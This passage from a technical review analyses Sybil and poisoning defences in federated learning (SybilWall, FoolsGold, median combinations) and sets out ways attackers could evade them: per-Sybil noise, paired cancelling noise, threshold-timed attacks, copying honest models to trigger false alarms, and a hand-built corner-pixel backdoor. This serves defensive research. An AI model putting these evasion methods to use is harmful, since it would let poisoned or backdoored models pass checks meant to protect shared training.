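The node leaves its own model out of the similarity comparison, since the attacker cannot tamper with it.

### From computing power to detection

SybilWall's protection depends on the attacker training one model for all its Sybils. Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that the attacker does this because it lacks the resources to train a separate one for each. Sybils in different parts of the network receive different honest models, so if each one averaged its own neighbours' models and trained the result, they would have different starting points and different histories. When they share one model, their histories are identical, so they are more alike than any two honest histories. Any node that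 holds two of these histories can then reduce the Sybils' weight to zero.

The first assumption is weak for small models. Training each Sybil separately takes about as much computing power as 13 ordinary participants have when $\varphi = 1$, and as much as 50 have when $\varphi = 4$. A single desktop computer could probably handle either case for the small clothing classifier. The assumption is more plausible for a model that needs hours of training on an expensive graphics card in each round.

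### Datasets and attack densities

Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall on the example network with four image datasets. They used a single-layer classifier for handwritten digits and clothing, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, for colour photographs and house numbers. Label flipping ran for 300 rounds and the backdoor attack for 1,450. They measured accuracy and attack success right after aggregation and averaged both over the honest nodes.

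Label flipping generally succeeded more often with LeNet-5. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suspect that Sybil histories from different rounds can differ more when the model has more parameters. These differences matter because a gossiped history may be several rounds old by the time a node compares it with its neighbour's current one.

The backdoor's success rate kept rising on all four datasets. Honest training does not correct a backdoor, so the effect of malicious updates that pass the similarity test accumulates. Accuracy levelled off much earlier on most datasets, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest that honest nodes could stop training at that point. Stopping might work for a single training run, but not for a network that keeps learning from new data.

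The comparison with other rules used the clothing images. At $\varphi = 1$, SybilWall stopped label flipping and had the highest accuracy of all the rules. It resisted the backdoor attack at first, but the attack's success rate rose as training went on. At $\varphi = 4$, both FoolsGold and SybilWall withstood both attacks. FoolsGold needs no gossip to find the Sybils in this case because every honest node has four identical ones among its neighbours. Werthenbach and Pouwelse claim only that SybilWall was the one method that was always among the best.

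They also varied the density $\varphi$ from 0.1 to 2 on handwritten digits, and both attacks became less successful as the attacker added Sybils. At $\varphi = 2$, every honest node has two Sybil neighbours to compare. At $\varphi = 0.1$, the attacker needs only two Sybils for its ten attack edges, so an honest node next to one of them has to wait for the other's history to arrive by gossip, which may take many steps. Label flipping did become less successful over time, probably because the nodes accumulated more histories.

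Werthenbach and Pouwelse conclude that SybilWall removes the incentive to create many Sybils. This is an achievement against an attacker who sends the same model from every Sybil, but they tested only this kind of attack, which is the easiest to detect by similarity. The result also means that an attacker does better with a few Sybils than with many, and SybilWall cannot detect a lone attacker.

### Adding noise

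An attacker can make its Sybils look different without training them separately. Suppose the Sybils share a model $v$, and each adds its own random vector whose length is $\sigma$ times that of $v$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent random vectors are almost at right angles to each other and to $v$. The inner product of two Sybils' models is therefore still about $\|v\|^2$, while the squared length of each has grown to $(1+\sigma^2)\|v\|^2$. Their expected cosine similarity is about

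$$\frac{\|v\|^2}{(1+\sigma^2)\,\|v\|^2} = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

The last column shows the weight that FoolsGold's formula would give each Sybil if at least one client resembled nobody:

| Relative size of noise, $\sigma$ | Expected similarity | Weight of each Sybil |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 |

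This fits the hospital experiment by Tertulino and colleagues, where FoolsGold withstood noise of 0.1 and 0.3 but failed at 1.

Adding the noise takes only one random number per parameter, roughly the computation needed to process a few training images. By comparison, an honest node in the example network goes through its roughly 600 clothing images ten times per round, processing about 6,000 images in total.

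Comparing histories gives some protection against noise that is redrawn each round. Over $T$ rounds, the shared part of a history grows in proportion to $T$, while the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the similarity rises to $1/(1+\sigma^2/T)$. With $\sigma = 1$, it reaches 0.99 after 100 rounds. The attacker can keep it at 0.5 by giving each Sybil its own noise vector and reusing that vector in every round.

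A poisoned model may no longer do what the attacker wants if the added noise is as large as the model itself. With a server, the attacker can cancel the noise. Fung and colleagues describe two Sybils that send $a + \zeta$ and $a - \zeta$, where $a$ is the poisoned update and $\zeta$ is a random vector. The sum is still $2a$, and if $\zeta$ is as long as $a$ and at right angles to it, the similarity of the two updates is exactly zero. This works less well in a gossip network at $\varphi = 1$, because each honest node has one Sybil neighbour and so receives only one of the two updates.

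But the attacker can also put the noise in parameters that barely affect the model's answers. In images of handwritten digits, many pixels near the edge are black in nearly every image, so the weights for those pixels can take almost any value without changing the answers. Fung and colleagues tested paired noise on digits, and the attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters. When FoolsGold compared only the most important 10% or fewer, the attack failed almost completely. At 1%, however, the model's accuracy began to fall because honest clients also started to look alike. SybilWall has no such filter, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse leave adding one to future research.

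Some attacks still work when Sybils add random noise to make their updates differ. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (2024) added such noise to the otherwise identical updates of fake users, who made up at most 0.5% of all users, and the attack still succeeded against plain averaging. Checks for exact copies are even easier to evade. *PoCQ* searches a public ledger for participants who copied an update exactly, but slightly changing a single parameter is enough to avoid a match.

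### Waiting until the similarity is low

Fung and colleagues also designed an attack on FoolsGold's memory. Before each round, the Sybils compute how similar their histories are. If the similarity is below a threshold $M$, they send poisoned updates. Otherwise they send noise until it falls below $M$.

A low threshold makes the Sybils harder to detect but also less effective, because they attack less often. If they send poisoned updates in only a quarter of the rounds, the attacker needs four times as many Sybils for the same influence. In a test with two Sybils on handwritten digits, FoolsGold detected the attack whenever $M$ was above 0.27. An earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), reports that a threshold of 0.01 would require at least ten Sybils for every honest client who opposes the attack.

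An attacker who can create unlimited identities can offset a factor of ten by adding more Sybils. The factor matters more when something else limits their number. If puzzles restrict the attacker to 20 Sybils, for example, this attack gives them the influence of only two. The attacker would then do better to use noise, which does not require any Sybil to pause.

### Honest nodes that look like Sybils

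These defences can also penalize honest nodes for resembling other nodes. In one test on network traffic, FoolsGold wrongly penalized an honest client for colluding with the only attacker. Fung and colleagues require clients' data to be sufficiently dissimilar, but data from two branches of one company or two phones in one family may be too similar.

The problem is probably worse without a server, because gossip is meant to make the honest models more alike. Suppose the highest similarity between an honest node's history and any other is 0.95 for most nodes, but 0.98 for two neighbours with nearly the same data. Most nodes then have a trust value of 0.05 and the two neighbours 0.02, which rescale to 1 and 0.4. Ignoring pardoning, the two neighbours each get a weight of about 0.1, although no one has attacked. The attack also becomes easier, because Sybils need noise of only $\sigma = 0.23$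 to lower their similarity to 0.95, the level of most honest nodes.

An attacker could cause such false alarms on purpose. FoolsGold's threat model rules this out because clients see only the global model, not each other's updates. In a gossip network, however, a Sybil receives its neighbours' models and can send one on as its own, one round late. Its history will then be almost identical to the honest node's. Any node that holds both histories gives both a weight near zero, and pardoning does not help because the two have equally high similarities. Signatures do not prevent this, because the Sybil signs the copied history with its own key.

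To isolate a victim with four honest neighbours, the attacker would need four copying Sybils whose histories reach the victim by gossip. These four would not need attack edges to the victim. A fifth Sybil, connected to the victim and sending an unusual model, would then be the only neighbour with any weight. Nobody seems to have tested this attack, but SybilWall's published rules do not prevent it.

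### Why no worst-case bound follows

Fung and colleagues' convergence proof for FoolsGold shows that if every Sybil's weight goes to zero and every honest client's weight goes to one, training proceeds as if the Sybils were not there. With the default setting, these weights require honest clients to have similarities below about 0.38 and Sybils to have similarities above about 0.62. The proof does not depend on the number of Sybils, so the guarantee would hold even if they made up 99% of all clients.

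FoolsGold's guarantee holds for any number of Sybils, but only if they send similar updates, and the attacker alone decides whether they do. The proof derives this similarity from the assumption that all Sybils follow the same poisoned objective and do nothing to hide it. A bound such as $f < n/2$ makes no assumption about what the attackers send, but it requires something to limit their number.

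Outside this condition, similarity weighting by itself gives no guarantee against even one attacker. A lone Byzantine node with an unusual model gets full weight, and the weighted average doesn't limit how far one input can move it, so the breakdown point is a single node when attackers may send anything. Fung and colleagues exclude oversized updates from their threat model because other defences can detect them.

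A better way of comparing models would not solve the problem. At $\varphi = 1$ the attacker receives all 99 honest models. Suppose it creates 99 Sybils, and each sends one of these models plus the same small change $b$. Any two Sybils are exactly as far apart as the two honest nodes whose models they copied, so a rule that uses only the distances between models has no basis for preferring either group. Charikar and colleagues describe the same problem with shifted data.

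In a single-layer classifier, the attacker can construct $b$ without training, by raising the weights that connect a few corner pixels to the chosen class. The model then assigns any image with a bright square in that corner to the chosen class, and classifies images with a dark corner as before. For deeper networks, the attacker would have to train once to find $b$, and it might not work equally well on every model.

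A node's own model could break the tie, but SybilWall leaves it out of the comparison. A distance test like BALANCE's includes it, though a small $b$ might well pass.

### What a median adds

Defences that look for similar updates miss a lone attacker, but a robust aggregator such as a median can outvote one, so it makes sense to combine the two. Fung and colleagues combined FoolsGold, which looks for similarity, with MultiKrum, set for one bad input. They tested the combination against five Sybils that flipped labels and a separate attacker whose updates pointed directly at its own goal. FoolsGold alone missed the separate attacker and MultiKrum alone failed to stop the Sybils, but the combination stopped both.

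Werthenbach and Pouwelse tried three combinations with SybilWall on the house-number images:

- **Median of the best half:** the node ranks the models by SybilWall's weights and takes the median of the top 50%.
- **Weighted median:** the node uses SybilWall's weights in a median of all the models.
- **Krum filter:** the node gives no weight to the model with the lowest Krum score. This is the model that Krum itself would have chosen, so the filter treats the most central model as the most suspicious.

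All three lowered the attack success rate but also reduced accuracy somewhat. The weighted median gave the lowest attack success rate but was much less accurate than the others. The Krum filter was almost as accurate as plain SybilWall but gave the least extra protection. Werthenbach and Pouwelse prefer the median of the best half, which kept the attack success rate nearly as low as the weighted median did and lost less accuracy.

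The median also brings back the need for an honest majority, now among the models that pass the similarity test, so the combination can be worse than a median alone. At a node with four honest neighbours and four Sybils, a plain median still resists the attack. But if the Sybils add enough noise to make their models less similar to each other than the honest neighbours' models are, they take the top places in SybilWall's ranking. The top half then consists of the node's own model and three or four Sybil models, and the attacker controls the median.

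Ergisi and colleagues build both assumptions into one score for server-based training. The first factor is higher when an update is close to the others, but it ignores the update's nearest neighbours, so Sybils in a tight group cannot raise each other's scores. The second measures how much an update and its nearest neighbours vary, and it is zero for a group of $f$ identical Sybils. The server multiplies the two factors, discards the $f$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest, weighted by score. With 10% to 30% malicious clients, this method preserved accuracy on very uneven data in cases where other robust rules failed.

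Sybils that add too little noise now score badly on the second factor, and those that add too much score badly on the first. An attacker that matches the spread of the honest updates can still score well on both. The server must also know $f$, which must be less than half of all clients, so the method again needs a limit on the number of Sybils.
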